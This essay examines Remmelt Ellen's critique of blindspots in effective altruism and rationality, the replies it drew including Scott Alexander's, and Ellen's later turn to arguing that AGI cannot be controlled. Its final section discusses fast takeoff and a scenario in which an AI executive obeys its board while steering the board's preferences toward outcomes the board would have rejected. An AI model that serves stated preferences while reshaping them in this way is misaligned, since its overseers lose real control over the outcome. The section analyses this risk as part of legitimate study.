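# Remmelt Ellen's "Some blindspots in rationality and effective altruism": its claims, the replies, and Ellen's later view of AI safety work

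## Why was the post written, and what does it claim?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do good most effectively. The philosophers Peter Singer and William MacAskill, in their introduction to the *EA Handbook*, describe a community built around "aiming to do the most good that one can". The rationality community, which overlaps with EA, gathers around the website LessWrong and studies how to reason and decide better. *58 minutes with … Julia Galef* (2021), Benjamin Wallace's New York magazine profile of one of its best-known figures, describes people who try to rid their minds of cognitive biases and apply probabilistic reasoning to every part of life.

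On 21 March 2021, Remmelt Ellen posted the essay *Some blindspots in rationality and effective altruism* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ellen organised projects in effective altruism and later helped run AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out AI safety research. The essay, which Ellen also posted on LessWrong, describes what rationalists and effective altruists habitually fail to notice. Ellen writes as an insider, using "we" throughout.

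### A podcast and an email

The essay started as a complaint about a podcast. Julia Galef, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, had interviewed Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the blockchain platform Ethereum, in the Rationally Speaking episode *Intellectual honesty, cryptocurrency, & more (Vitalik Buterin)* (2021). Their topics included Glen Weyl, an economist who had been criticising EA for two years. Weyl founded RadicalxChange, a community that works on new democratic and economic institutions. In 2019 the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours had asked him about the intellectual errors of the rationality and EA communities, in *Glen Weyl on radical institutional reforms*. Weyl published an essay against technocracy later that year, and the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed it in January 2021 and was unconvinced.

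Ellen thought Galef and Buterin had missed Weyl's main point, that EA donors pay too little attention to the people whose lives they affect. Weyl had spent a lot of time asking members of the black community and other groups for their perspectives, and reported learning more from that than from earlier theoretical work. But Ellen thought Weyl's criticism lacked nuance, since EA donors also support GiveDirectly, which gives poor people cash to spend as they like. Ellen also found that critics of EA often seem unfair and short of specific examples.

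Ellen emailed Galef and offered a summary of what the communities overlook. Galef was interested, particularly in how limited contact with other cultures might bias EA views on philanthropy. Ellen had read about 150 psychology papers and had 75 pages of technical explanation, intended for a series about a tool for mapping the blindspots of groups. The summary for Galef condensed those pages to 7, and a refined version of it became the post. That history helps explain why the post states many of its claims in a line or two, with an example in brackets and no supporting argument.

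### What the two communities look at

Broadly, Ellen argues that EAs and rationalists "often focus on analysing how an abstract thing will function". Ellen uses *brightspot* for an aspect of the world that a group habitually attends to and *blindspot* for one it habitually misses. They come in pairs because nobody can attend to everything. In a companion post, *A parable of brightspots and blindspots*, a group of pioneers points a headlight into fog and can light up nearby details or distant outlines, but not both.

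Ellen calls EA's styles of thinking "usefully biased", expects other groups to have blindspots too, and did not intend the list that follows as a list of faults. The proposed remedy is for EAs to find people who notice what EAs overlook, and to understand them well enough to work with them. Ellen told one commenter that EAs could do this without widening their own focus or adopting other mental styles. The framework does not rank any outside view above EA's, although Ellen later admitted to an implicit preference.

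The post sets out six main contrasts.

**Future over past.** Ellen writes that EAs readily imagine new possibilities but neglect case studies and historical accounts when they predict how a project will affect its beneficiaries. Some conservative cultures, by contrast, value passing on what earlier generations learned more highly. As a result of EA's habit, Ellen argues, people redo work that others have already done. When a commenter asked for examples, Ellen's included the organisers of local EA groups, who had worked out how to run a group from first principles or by asking other EA organisers, when they could also have consulted established youth movements.

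Ellen says EAs favour **far over near** in four ways. They focus on remote scenarios, such as an existential risk, rather than a current civic issue. They also focus on remote places, as when they choose global poverty over local homelessness. They stand back from the things and people around them, for example by planning how to contain a pandemic while others do fieldwork. And they consider their subject apart from anyone's particular identity, as when writers on LessWrong analyse "game-theoretic agents", while an animal activist rescues one caged animal.

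Ellen argues that rationalists favour precise sorting over imprecise sorting, distilling individuals into abstract types and dropping context-specific details as noise. Ellen conjectures that autistic traits explain this. According to the post, rationalists have more pronounced autistic traits on average, and autistic people tend to need a closer match before they accept two things as the same. Small deviations would then make things ambiguous and new settings messy, and abstraction would bring relief. Ellen says outsiders have the opposite difficulty, because they cannot tell what a "game-theoretic agent" would be in real life. Ellen also contrasts rationalists with peasants who hesitated to speculate about places they had never seen when the psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed them.

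**Structures over processes.** By a structure Ellen means something fixed that has a location, such as a place, a body or a stable identity. A process is an ongoing change, such as a transition, a movement or an interaction. Someone thinking in structures asks where a thing is likely to turn up, rather than when and where a change will start again. Ellen regards thinking in structures as a Western habit. English sentences are built around subjects and objects, and Westerners often place a cause inside a thing or person, as when they speak of a growth gene or an aggressive personality. Ellen's examples of a process-based view are Native American languages built around verbs and an interpretation of Dzogchen, a Tibetan Buddhist teaching. Some readers found this contrast confusing, and it is the hardest of the six to connect to any decision an EA organisation makes.

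**Independent individuals over the interdependent collective.** Because EAs like categories that exclude one another, Ellen argues, they lose sight of the relations between the things they have sorted. Interdependence in Ellen's sense is a stronger idea than one thing depending on another: several parties each exist as they do only on condition of the others. Ellen's example, added after publication, is climate change. Carbon emissions come from particular activities, among them intensive animal farming, clearing trees for farmland and firewood, and burning biomass. These also harm the people who live nearby, through respiratory illness and cycles of poverty. Someone who treats emissions as a single global quantity will miss projects that address the local and the global harm together. (Ellen later judged this account too linear to illustrate the point well.)

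**External over internal.** EAs and rationalists try to describe the world impartially, and Ellen thinks this leads them to disregard personal interpretations where those matter, such as a friend's needs and constraints when they advise that friend on a career. Ellen grants that many of them check how the other person is feeling, and that some are keen on meditation and introspection, but argues that they miss how their own community feels from inside and how it affects the society around it. According to Ellen, staff at 80,000 Hours did not notice how their general career recommendations were affecting the wider EA community. On LessWrong, enough members felt unwelcome and lonely that others started Project Hufflepuff to make the community friendlier.

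Ellen labels the remaining contrasts speculative. The seventh contrasts forecasting with interpreting. Ellen says EAs calibrate probabilities for a few chosen variables, while a good venture capitalist interprets many signs in a technological landscape and spots openings that others miss, often while being overconfident about the details. The eighth contrasts pursuing gains with preventing losses, and Ellen uses it to compare the founders of different EA-aligned institutes, based on what he calls stereotyped impressions. The ninth contrasts stable mental representations with beliefs grounded in the senses, and is little more than a table of terms. A tenth heading, on non-duality, has two lines under it.

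### The psychology behind the scheme

The contrasts draw on two bodies of research. One concerns psychological distance, the idea that people think more abstractly about things that are remote in time, space, social relation or likelihood. Rationalists knew it mostly through the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote about "near" and "far" modes of thought. Ellen complained in the comments that rationalists had built on Hanson's version with little reference to other academic work, and that a psychology researcher who looked into one of Hanson's extensions had found no support for it in other studies. Maximilian Maier and colleagues later corrected for the tendency of positive results to get published, and reported in 2022 that the published literature on psychological distance substantially overestimates the effects.

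The other source is *Culture and the Self*, a 1991 paper by Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama, which Ellen quotes at length. Markus and Kitayama contrast a Western view, in which a person is self-contained and acts from inner traits and motives, with a view in which a person's conduct depends on what others in the relationship think, feel and do. In 2016, Vivian Vignoles and colleagues published surveys of adults from 33 countries. They found support for some of Markus and Kitayama's predictions, but cultures did not fit on a single scale from independent to interdependent, because people in different regions were independent in some respects and interdependent in others.

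How much this damages Ellen's case is debatable. A weak experiment on college students does not settle whether EAs neglect the past or the people they affect. But Ellen did not measure EAs on either scale and instead placed them using examples and personal impressions. The research supports these less strongly than a reader in 2021 might have supposed.

### Who corrects a mistaken belief?

The most consequential argument in Ellen's post comes under the second contrast. Ellen argues that EAs try to help people far away from them, so they get little or no feedback on the results. A donor in London, for example, will not notice that a village had no use for a project. To correct their beliefs, EAs rely on trusted collaborators who understand what they are trying to do. But those collaborators share their mental habits and their backgrounds, which Ellen lists as Western academia, coding and engineering.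 The people and animals that EAs want to help live in poor villages, on factory farms, or in cultural groups that new technology will affect. The whole group is therefore likely to make any error that comes from the shared background, and agreement within the group is poor evidence that there is no such error.

Ellen also suggests that many EAs act from a "Calvinistic sense of responsibility" that they acquired in childhood and later extended to hypothetical strangers. Ellen distinguishes this from actually caring, and thinks it skews which information people look for.

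The argument depends on the claim that little feedback arrives, not on the claim about motives, which would be hard to test. The amount of feedback varies a lot between causes. Charities can run trials and surveys, and researchers can find out how many children in a district caught malaria without getting to know them. But a trial answers only the questions its designers thought to ask. Ellen's worry is strongest here, since the designers come from the same circle.

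### The charity judgements

Ellen supports the third contrast with a list of five judgements that, in hindsight, look "simplistic and naive". Ellen's complaint is that the people who made them relied on one metric, study or paradigm, forgot that extreme estimates tend to become less extreme when rechecked, ignored how people affect one another, or assumed that what was true in one setting would be true in another. One judgement concerns AI. The other four concern charity and community building, and Ellen gives each a single line, so readers have to look elsewhere for the case against them.

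The best example to work through is a ratio from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013), which helped to start the EA movement, Ord compared ways of spending money on HIV and AIDS. His figures came from DCP2, a large compendium of health economics, and count disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with a disability, weighted by its severity. Surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with AIDS, did the least good per dollar. Antiretroviral drugs did about 50 times as much as surgery, preventing transmission in pregnancy did 5 times as much as the drugs, condom distribution did about twice as much as that, and education for high-risk groups did about twice as much as condom distribution. Ord put the ratio between education and surgery at 1,400 to 1.

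To see what is wrong with such a number, suppose that ten programmes all avert exactly 5 DALYs per $1,000. Researchers' estimates are all off by a factor of three, too high for half the programmes and too low for the rest. The estimates range from about 1.7 to 15, so the "best" programme looks nine times as good as the "worst" even though all ten are equally good.

The problem remains even when programmes really do differ. Suppose the best programme averts 20 DALYs and the worst averts 1, a ratio of 20. If the estimate for the best is three times too high and the estimate for the worst is three times too low, the list shows 60 and 0.33, a ratio of 180. The errors could fall the other way, but on a long list some good programme will have had a lucky estimate and some poor one an unlucky estimate, and the best-to-worst ratio compares those two. The ratio also grows without limit as the worst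 programme's effect approaches zero, regardless of the best programme's effect.

Ord knew the figures were rough. The estimates for all 108 interventions in DCP2 ranged from 0.02 to 300 DALYs per $1,000, a ratio of 15,000. Ord pointed out that the ratio would still be 150 if the top figure were ten times too high and the bottom one ten times too low. The same adjustment would reduce the HIV ratio from 1,400 to 14.

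An allowance of that size was about right for one well-studied case. DCP2 estimated that insecticide-treated bednets averted 90 DALYs per $1,000. By 2022 the charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost of saving a life with nets at just under $5,000 in some countries, or about 6 DALYs averted per $1,000, a fifteenth of DCP2's figure. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) attributes some of that fall to donors having used up the best opportunities, and most of it to inaccuracy in the original estimates. It also argues that it is fairer to compare the best programmes with the average, since that is what a donor choosing at random could expect. In the raw data, the top 2.5% of programmes in a field are 8 to 20 times as effective as the average. After allowing for error, 80,000 Hours guesses that they are 3 to 10 times as effective.

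Ellen was right that the famous ratio is overstated, and a leading EA organisation came to a similar view two years later. The practical advice has held up better. GiveWell still recommended the bednet charity in 2022, and a tenfold advantage is plenty of reason to choose carefully. 80,000 Hours notes that the malaria death rate in Burkina Faso is about five times that in Kenya and about 50 times that in India, and that the benefit of a net varies in proportion. As Ellen would expect, a single figure for "bednets" hides this variation, but accounting for it makes the differences between options larger, which is awkward for Ellen's point about context.

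MacAskill claimed that one can do 100 times more good by giving to low-income countries. A standard argument for a figure that large assumes that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that an extra dollar is worth 1/*y* to somebody whose income is *y*. A dollar then does 100 times as much for a person on $500 a year as for a person on $50,000. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to EA, has used this rule to compare grants. The rule leaves out everything about a recipient except income, which is the kind of simplification Ellen has in mind. As a rough check, 80,000 Hours compared the health programmes in DCP2 with about 200 public health programmes in Britain, and found the programmes in poor countries 25 times as cost-effective on average and 38 times at the median. These figures are well below 100, and they are also raw estimates. But errors partly cancel in an average over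 many programmes, while they tend to inflate a best-to-worst ratio, so the gap between rich and poor countries is better supported than Ord's ratio of 1,400.

The leaflet estimate fared worst. Ellen attributes the figure of 1.4 animals saved per vegan leaflet to Animal Charity Evaluators. In an early plan for a better study, the organisation acknowledged that its analysis of leafleting relied mainly on one study from autumn 2012 and on anecdote. It published a full report in 2014 and replaced it in November 2017 with a new *Leafleting Intervention Report* by K. Greig. The new report pooled six randomised field trials, all with a substantial risk of bias.

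According to Animal Charity Evaluators' *ACE Highlight*, the trials gave no clear evidence that leaflets reduce how much meat, fish, eggs or dairy people consume in the following months. Most estimates leaned slightly towards an increase, though none differed reliably from zero. Animal Charity Evaluators also called it a mistake to have left the old report up so long without enough warnings.

This supports Ellen's point about relying on a single study, but it fits the feedback argument less well. Animals cannot give feedback on a leaflet, and researchers inside EA found the error without needing an outside community to point it out. They found it by collecting more trials and checking them more carefully, more than three years before Ellen's post.

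The last of the four judgements, which involves no estimate, concerns advice on community building. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports local EA groups, had advised organisers everywhere to use models that the staff had derived from Oxford. A model that suits a university town full of ambitious students may suit other places badly, and in this case the people affected were organisers who could object. Ellen reports that the staff opened the models to criticism and adapted them.

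## Were the criticisms fair, and how did Ellen answer the objections?

Commenters on the post mostly argued about how EAs think rather than about the individual charity judgements. Ellen replied at length and often conceded points.

### Do EAs assume that results carry over?

Ellen wrote that EAs and rationalists are naively confident that their models fit every context. A commenter, whom Ellen called Dan, disagreed. EAs support GiveDirectly's cash transfers in poor countries, but Dan doubted that they would expect similar benefits in a rich country, even if the payments were scaled to incomes there, and thought they would ask for randomised trials first.

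Ellen admitted to having overstated the point, at least for global health and poverty, where EAs test what they fund. But Ellen still had a narrower worry that the designers of field experiments often bring their measures from Western universities, and that these may miss what matters locally. Ellen quoted a claim that a programme against schistosomiasis, a disease people catch from water containing parasitic worms, had almost entirely missed people who fish for a living, even though they were the most likely to have the disease and were also spreading it.

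Ellen had not heard of any EA founder who began with open-ended fieldwork. A commenter replied that J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports also doing regular qualitative fieldwork, and that GiveDirectly holds unstructured focus groups with recipients. Ellen had not known about either. The commenter was unsure whether J-PAL counts as an EA organisation, and agreed that EAs collect less of this kind of feedback than they should. The broad claim about generalising therefore fails for charity, by Ellen's own account. Both sides believed the claim about open-ended feedback, but neither had measured anything.

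Two people asked about a related line in the post, that EAs care more about removing conflicts of interest on paper than about having "skin in the game" (a personal stake in the result). Ellen explained that people assessing Ellen's own projects had looked for ways an organiser might overpay themselves, but had paid less attention to whether the people giving advice would suffer if it was bad. Ellen said little can be done about the fact that a donor will never be harmed by a defective bednet, but EAs could defer more to experienced practitioners, who do suffer from their own mistakes. They could also help someone with a risky idea test it on a small scale instead of talking them out of it. This advice is practical, but the evidence for it comes from one person's experience of seeking grants.

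### Which wheels does EA reinvent?

When a commenter asked for examples of EAs redoing old work, Ellen mentioned organisers of local groups and a half-remembered claim that LessWrong's early writers had reinvented ideas from academic philosophy, perhaps in decision theory. Ellen could not find the source of that claim and invited counterexamples. Someone replied with links to two older discussions and argued that academics had not already worked out at least some of LessWrong's decision theory. One of the links partly supports Ellen's claim, because it concerns a kind of cooperation between AIs that academics had studied before. Ellen had not known of these cases and became less confident in the claim.

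Ellen also qualified this contrast in the post itself, which says that EA organisations had become more attached to established methods over time and that it mixes several meanings of "conservatism". Ellen later listed historical work by EAs, including Open Philanthropy's research on the history of philanthropy. The observation about local groups still has some value, but it concerns one kind of work and does not show that EAs in general neglect the past.

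### ChristianKl's counterexamples

The longest list of objections came from a LessWrong user called ChristianKl, who thought the post described rationalists wrongly on several counts.

ChristianKl responded to Ellen's contrast between structures and processes. He agreed that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of cognitive biases treats them as fixed structures, but pointed out that the Center for Applied Rationality teaches processes. In "focusing", people attend to a vague bodily sense of a problem until they can put it into words. In "double crux", two people who disagree search for a belief that would change both their minds. ChristianKl guessed that people who can only think in structures are more common in EA than among rationalists.

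Ellen liked this distinction and edited the post to apply the contrast mainly to EAs. A current or former Center staff member had told Ellen that the Center's training compensated for the habits on the list. Ellen still thought many rationalists see problems as structures by default.

In the exchange, Ellen also gave the contrast between structures and processes a practical use, which the post had not done. According to Ellen, people who made early grants for EA community building assessed the traits of the applicant, the place and the project idea. Ellen preferred to release money in stages, as users reported whether each piece of work had helped them. Ellen was applying for grants at the time and so had a personal stake in how funders made decisions. The proposal is clear enough, but a funder could understand and adopt it without knowing about the contrast.

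ChristianKl also objected to the phrase "Rationalists who detachedly and coolly model the external world" as the "straw Vulcan" accusation, which caricatures rational people as emotionless, like Spock in *Star Trek*. "We build pillow forts," ChristianKl wrote. Ellen, who had helped to build one, changed "Rationalists who" to "When rationalists" and explained that they make this mental move more often than other people do. ChristianKl answered that this was a different claim, because people can do one thing often and well without lacking other ways to think. Ellen did not want to argue further. ChristianKl was right, and the distinction matters for the whole post, because to show a blindspot Ellen needs evidence that people fail to use another way of thinking when it would help them.

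ChristianKl responded to the criticism about neglecting the past by mentioning progress studies, which looks at how past societies advanced, and Petrov Day, when rationalists remember a Soviet officer who judged a warning of nuclear attack to be false. Ellen agreed with all of this. But Petrov Day is weak evidence against Ellen's criticism, which was that EAs seldom use history to predict what a project will do.

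#### Dependence and interdependence

The hardest disagreement was over the claim that EAs view individuals as independent. ChristianKl replied that rationalists write constantly about how institutions constrain people. They discuss "moral mazes", large organisations whose incentives change their managers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, wrote *Inadequate Equilibria* about systems that stop individuals from fixing obvious problems.

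Ellen answered that these examples show dependence, not interdependence. Ellen thinks that drawing one arrow from a person to an institution and another back only places two one-way accounts side by side. Interdependent thinking would mean considering both parties at once and seeing each as conditional on the other.

Ellen's clearest illustration is that a gene's effect can depend on the environment, even if twin researchers might attribute half of the variation in a trait to genes. Suppose that neither a gene nor childhood trauma affects aggression by itself, but a person with both scores 10 points higher. If 10% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers suffer trauma, carriers score 1 point higher on average. If 90% of each group do, carriers score 9 points higher, so neither number is the effect of the gene alone.

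Ellen compares this to a Cartesian frame, a mathematical model of an agent in its surroundings. The frame has a set *A* of ways the agent can be, a set *E* of ways the environment can be, and a function *A* × *E* → *W* that assigns a possible world to each pair. The agent's choice alone does not determine the world. Similarly, a charity's programme might succeed only where local officials cooperate.

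Statisticians call this an interaction, and they can estimate it if they vary both factors. It is a real source of error but not foreign to Western science. Ellen's definition also became harder to test as the discussion went on. ChristianKl gave the example of Anthony Fauci, who influenced the research institute he led and was largely influenced by it. Ellen replied that the word referred to a way of perceiving, not to facts about the two parties. Under that definition, Ellen can dismiss any example of EAs tracking mutual influence as the wrong sort of perception, and nobody else can check whether that is correct.

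In a later comment, Ellen gave a version of the criticism that is easier to check against EA research. Julia Galef had suggested that EAs already think about interdependence when they worry about a project's indirect harms. Ellen conceded that EAs pay more attention to causal dependencies than the post allowed. But Ellen argued that they usually imagine one person acting and follow the consequences forward, and rarely model several actors responding to one another. Ellen could not recall much EA research on the root causes of a problem, such as the economic and social pressures that led farmers to industrialise livestock production.

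### Would EA lose something by changing?

Another commenter thought that complaints about EA's narrowness only make sense if EA hopes to become the dominant approach to charity. If it is one approach among many, it can specialise and leave other work to others. Ellen agreed, and did not want EAs to take up every style of thinking.

The commenter then said that EAs should get better at learning from people who do not talk about expected value or cost-effectiveness, at least when translation does not take too much effort. But the commenter thought it would be "extremely dangerous" to make EA less elitist, less nerdy and less full of jargon, and compared this to diluting coffee with apple juice for people who dislike coffee. In the commenter's view, these shared oddities hold the community together, and its members would drift away without them. The commenter did not think Ellen was asking for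 this change. Ellen replied that some of the jargon was silly and made it harder for EAs to follow even one another's reasoning.

The objection shows why the remedy is difficult, but it does not refute the post. Ellen's main argument was that EAs correct their beliefs by talking to people like themselves. If the culture that keeps EAs together also filters out people who think differently, the commenter was defending one of the causes of the problem.

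Ellen later clarified the scope of the claims in a comment and apologized for not having done so in the post. Ellen wrote that both communities are loose clusters of differing groups, and that the contrasts describe how members most often frame problems, compared with other communities. Ellen had left out exceptions to keep the main point clear, and hoped nobody would use the list as a personality test. This makes the claims more reasonable but harder to settle, because neither a counterexample such as pillow forts nor a few examples in brackets can show whether a statement about average tendencies is true. That would take a comparison between EAs and other groups, which Ellen had not made.

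### Scott Alexander's essay

In July 2022 Scott Alexander published *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* and used Ellen's post as his example of a kind of criticism he disliked. Some people in EA had just launched a $100,000 prize for the best criticisms of the movement. Alexander expected somebody to object that EA welcomes criticism of details so that it can ignore criticism of its foundations, but he thought the reverse was true.

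Alexander drew his example from psychiatry, his own profession. At the American Psychiatric Association's 2019 meeting, speakers in session after session accused the field of racism and other deep failings, and he thought any psychiatrist there would have agreed enthusiastically. But psychiatrists get offended if someone asks why they prescribe esketamine for treatment-resistant depression instead of ordinary ketamine, which is a mixture of esketamine and its mirror-image molecule. The question is minor and technical, but it implies that a particular doctor is failing particular patients. Alexander calls criticism of a field's basic assumptions *paradigmatic* and criticism of an identifiable decision *specific*.

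His example of specific criticism in EA was researcher Nuño Sempere's *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet on Criminal Justice Reform*. It argued that the criminal justice grants did much less good than the funder's other programmes, that this had been easy to notice, and that Open Philanthropy still continued them for some time before stopping.

Alexander saw three differences between Sempere's critique and Ellen's post. He could not have guessed Sempere's conclusion in advance, but he could guess Ellen's, because "We are all more interconnected than we think" is a standard piece of wisdom and "nobody ever says the opposite". He could name people who would lose status if Sempere was right, but nobody who would if Ellen was. Sempere's critique also led to an obvious action, cancelling the programme. ClaireZabel (2022), who worked at Open Philanthropy but not on those grants, quoted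 this passage in an EA Forum linkpost, *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism, ACX*.

Alexander summarised Ellen's post in four points, and they do not match it well.

| Alexander's summary | Ellen's post |
|---|---|
| EAs treat people as individuals, and need to get better at collectivist thinking. | EAs "neglect the ways persons and things are causally interdependent". Ellen does not tell them to become collectivists. |
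| EAs use "semi-Aristotelian logical reasoning" and should learn the process-based view of traditional cultures. | EAs see a world of parts that have locations, and "some traditional cultures" see processes. Ellen does not discuss Aristotle or logic, or ask EAs to convert. |
| Impartiality and objectivity are illusions. | The attempt to be impartial leads EAs to disregard personal interpretations "when those are actually relevant". |
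| EAs think in dualist terms, while many enlightened people have claimed that reality is non-dual. | Two lines in the speculative part place the internal and the external alike within awareness and material reality. |

The first summary is close except for the recommendation. The third is wrong because Ellen never calls objectivity an illusion, and the fourth gives a passing remark the same weight as the main contrasts. Alexander warned that the list was a selection and might not be fair or representative. He later said he was probably being "terribly unfair" to Ellen, whose work he appreciated.

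Alexander also left out the parts of Ellen's post that best meet his own tests. Nobody could guess from general wisdom that an estimate of 1.4 animals saved per leaflet was unreliable. If it was, Animal Charity Evaluators loses some status and should withdraw the figure. Ellen names those responsible for the community building models from Oxford and implies that they should adapt the models. The complaint about career advice from 80,000 Hours is similar. In all three cases the organisation had already changed course, but Open Philanthropy had also ended its criminal justice programme before Alexander wrote. Ellen's judgement about Yudkowsky's picture of AI named a prominent rationalist and drew a direct challenge, as Alexander's theory predicts.

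Sempere argued the case in detail, so readers could dispute the numbers, while Ellen gave each judgement one line. The six contrasts, which fill most of the post, also do badly on the tests, because they aren't aimed at anyone in particular and it is hard to say what an EA should do differently after learning that EAs think in structures.

### Is individualism a fault?

Alexander responded to the claim about individualism by arguing that more individualist countries are richer and better to live in, that the same holds for regions and social networks within them, and that more intelligent people tend to be more individualist in psychological tests. If EA were to move in either direction, he would be more interested in making it even more individualist, but he did not think this was worth trying because nobody knows how to move a community along that spectrum.

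These correlations do not settle much, because wealth may make people individualist, and a rich country's donors can still misjudge what a village needs. Vignoles and colleagues found that cultures do not fit on one scale, which is a problem for Alexander as well as for Ellen. The appeal to intelligence may also be circular. If intelligence tests reward the habits in dispute, such as sorting things into abstract categories, people with those habits will score higher because of how the tests are designed.

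Alexander's argument also weakens one of his own tests, which is whether anyone ever says the opposite of Ellen's claim, because Alexander readily said the opposite himself. Ellen noticed this too, and wrote that "Scott's response on individualism speaks for itself".

### Ellen's reply, and the case for general criticism

Alexander printed Ellen's reply in a follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism* (2022). Ellen accepted that some claims in the post were vague, and admitted to some signalling of goodwill towards diverse people and of Ellen's own intellectual work. But Ellen denied repeating what the community already approved of, and had felt "quite some tension" about posting. Ellen wrote that the distinctions were specific and fairly consistent with one another, and that they drew on dozens of papers and many rounds of feedback.

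Ellen and Alexander mean different things by "specific". Ellen's distinctions are defined and fit into a larger scheme, whereas Alexander wanted a decision that somebody got wrong. Most of Ellen's contrasts, though precise, don't identify such a decision.

The same reply contains an objection from Glen Weyl, whose perspective the post was supposed to convey. Ellen first spoke to Weyl after writing it, and Weyl said the post roughly resonated but missed a lot of the diversity of human cultures. Hindu religious ideas, for example, can also be very abstract and far removed from everyday life. This objection damages the scheme more than Alexander's complaint does, because Ellen had treated distance and abstraction as habits that set EAs apart.

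Remmelt Ellen also added a note at the top of the post, thanking Alexander for his "humble descriptions". Ellen meant the contrasts to help EAs understand what outsiders notice without translating it back into their own usual terms, since criticism is no use to people who misunderstand each other. The contrasts were not meant to make EAs less individualist, although Ellen admitted to an implicit preference and thought Alexander had one in the other direction. The aim of understanding outsiders is consistent with the original post and gives EAs something to do, though Ellen leaves them to work out which outsiders to approach and what to ask.

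Alexander advised collecting specific failures. He thought that new paradigms come after anomalies build up, and that the most important anomaly for Newton's theory of gravity was an error of about forty arc-seconds per century in Mercury's orbit. Similarly, he thought a hundred critiques like Sempere's might reveal some broader fault in EA. Several commenters disputed the history. Chaostician pointed out that astronomers had already attributed the error to an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan, and that Einstein reached relativity mainly through thought experiments. Another commenter, archpawn, agreed that Einstein was looking for elegance, but doubted that this approach works well outside mathematics and physics. The example therefore supports Alexander less than he thought, but EA differs from physics, and a record of failed grants is probably a better guide for a funder than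 a thought experiment.

The best defence of general criticism came from an anonymous reader who had reviewed *The Anti-Politics Machine*, James Ferguson's book about a failed development project in Lesotho, for a contest on Alexander's blog. The reviewer explained that graduate courses in development economics assign the book so that students will recognise similar mistakes. When critics in that field complain about individualism or neglect of culture, they often have particular failures in mind. They state the complaint in general terms because most readers know nothing about World Bank projects in Lesotho in the 1970s, and a full explanation would take several hundred pages. The reviewer had found many of these arguments "dumb" before taking the courses. Alexander agreed with all of the reviewer's points.

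How much this helps Ellen depends on what each claim is based on. Ellen had organised EA projects for years and knew of cases of poor advice to local groups and frustrating grant applications, so the claims about community building may well summarise real experience. The claims about villages in poor countries were based mostly on psychology papers and Weyl's interviews, and Ellen had written to Galef that most rationalists, "me included", had spent little time living in other cultures.

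## What did the post say about AI risk, and how did Ellen come to think AGI cannot be controlled?

The 2021 post has only a few remarks about AI, and they are much more modest than Ellen's later claims. Ellen dropped the planned series on blindspots to argue that nobody can keep artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work) safe for humans.

The first judgement that Ellen lists as naive in hindsight is Yudkowsky's picture of a single AGI that repeatedly improves itself by rewriting its own code. Two of Ellen's criticisms of the listed judgements, that they rely on one paradigm and ignore society, could apply to this picture.

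In the speculative part of the post, Ellen writes that AI safety researchers try to forecast AGI's arrival more accurately instead of looking for other interpretations that would help people develop beneficial AI. Ellen gives no example of such an interpretation there. Ellen also compares founders' motives. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom each started out leading a techno-optimistic institute, and Ellen thinks they turned to preventing AI disaster so as not to miss out on utopia. Ellen presents the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent extreme suffering in the future, as a cautious counterpart run by people who guard against losses. One of its employees told Ellen that its operations were looser than that. Ellen's later argument does not depend on this comparison.

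### Had anyone overturned the fast takeoff?

Ellen first wrote that some applied machine learning researchers had "later overturned" Yudkowsky's view. A LessWrong commenter went back to Yudkowsky's essay, by then 13 years old, and found it a reasonable summary of fast takeoff, a view that many people still held. In a fast takeoff, an AI improves itself so quickly that it far outstrips humans within a short time. The commenter objected that "overturned" made the debate sound finished. Ellen offered "rebutted and reframed in finer detail", the commenter suggested "disputed", and Ellen changed the post.

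The commenter had the impression that most people on LessWrong, though not an overwhelming majority, had come to expect a gradual takeoff, mainly because of the researcher Paul Christiano. Ellen roughly agreed, but neither had figures. The commenter vaguely remembered a thread of predictions, and Ellen knew of a survey whose results nobody had published yet.

Ellen named Christiano, Andrew Critch, David Krueger and Ben Garfinkel as researchers who had found serious flaws in Yudkowsky's view, and described all four as members of the AI safety community. Ellen also admitted having been "sloppy" with the example in a way that helped the post's broader claims. As with the leaflet estimate, insiders had criticised the judgement without waiting for people who think differently.

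### The AI that obeys its board

Ellen applied the post's ideas to AI more successfully in a comment about Critch's "Production Web", a scenario in which AI systems run companies. In Ellen's version, a board buys an AI chief executive, which asks the directors what they want and plans accordingly. But the directors' answers depend on their recent dealings with other people and on how hard competitors are pressing them, and the AI's actions affect both.

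Let *p* be the preferences the board states this quarter. The AI picks the action *a* that best serves *p*. Next quarter's preferences depend on *p*, on *a*, and on what rival companies' AIs did, *r*, so *p*′ = *f*(*p*, *a*, *r*). An AI that takes *p* as given ignores its own effect on *p*′. Suppose the board starts out caring equally about profits and staff. The AI cuts prices to win customers, the rivals' AIs cut theirs, and the frightened directors announce that survival comes first. The AI then dismisses half the staff. It has followed the board's instructions throughout, but the board would have rejected this outcome at the start.

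Ellen blames "assumptions of structure", the belief that people have stable inner preferences that an AI can read off and serve. Seeing the danger requires attention to the process by which preferences change and to several parties influencing one another at once, so the post's two most abstract contrasts have a practical use here. However, Critch came up with the scenario without Ellen's scheme, so AI safety researchers can evidently see such problems without it. Ellen claimed that they usually underrate how severe this one is.

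At this point Ellen still thought a remedy was conceivable. Developers could design a service that accounts for the loop, and boards could be self-aware enough to buy it even though it would make less money.

### From blindspots to AGI

Ellen later added a note to the post, saying that the series on mapping blindspots had given way to "new AGI-misalignment arguments that very much fall in attentional blindspot 1 to 6". Ellen did not say in the note which arguments fall in which blindspots. The later argument treats AGI as a changing population of parts, which may relate to the contrast between structures and processes. It also traces how the parts and their surroundings affect each other, which may relate to interdependence. The connection to the neglect of the past is less clear.

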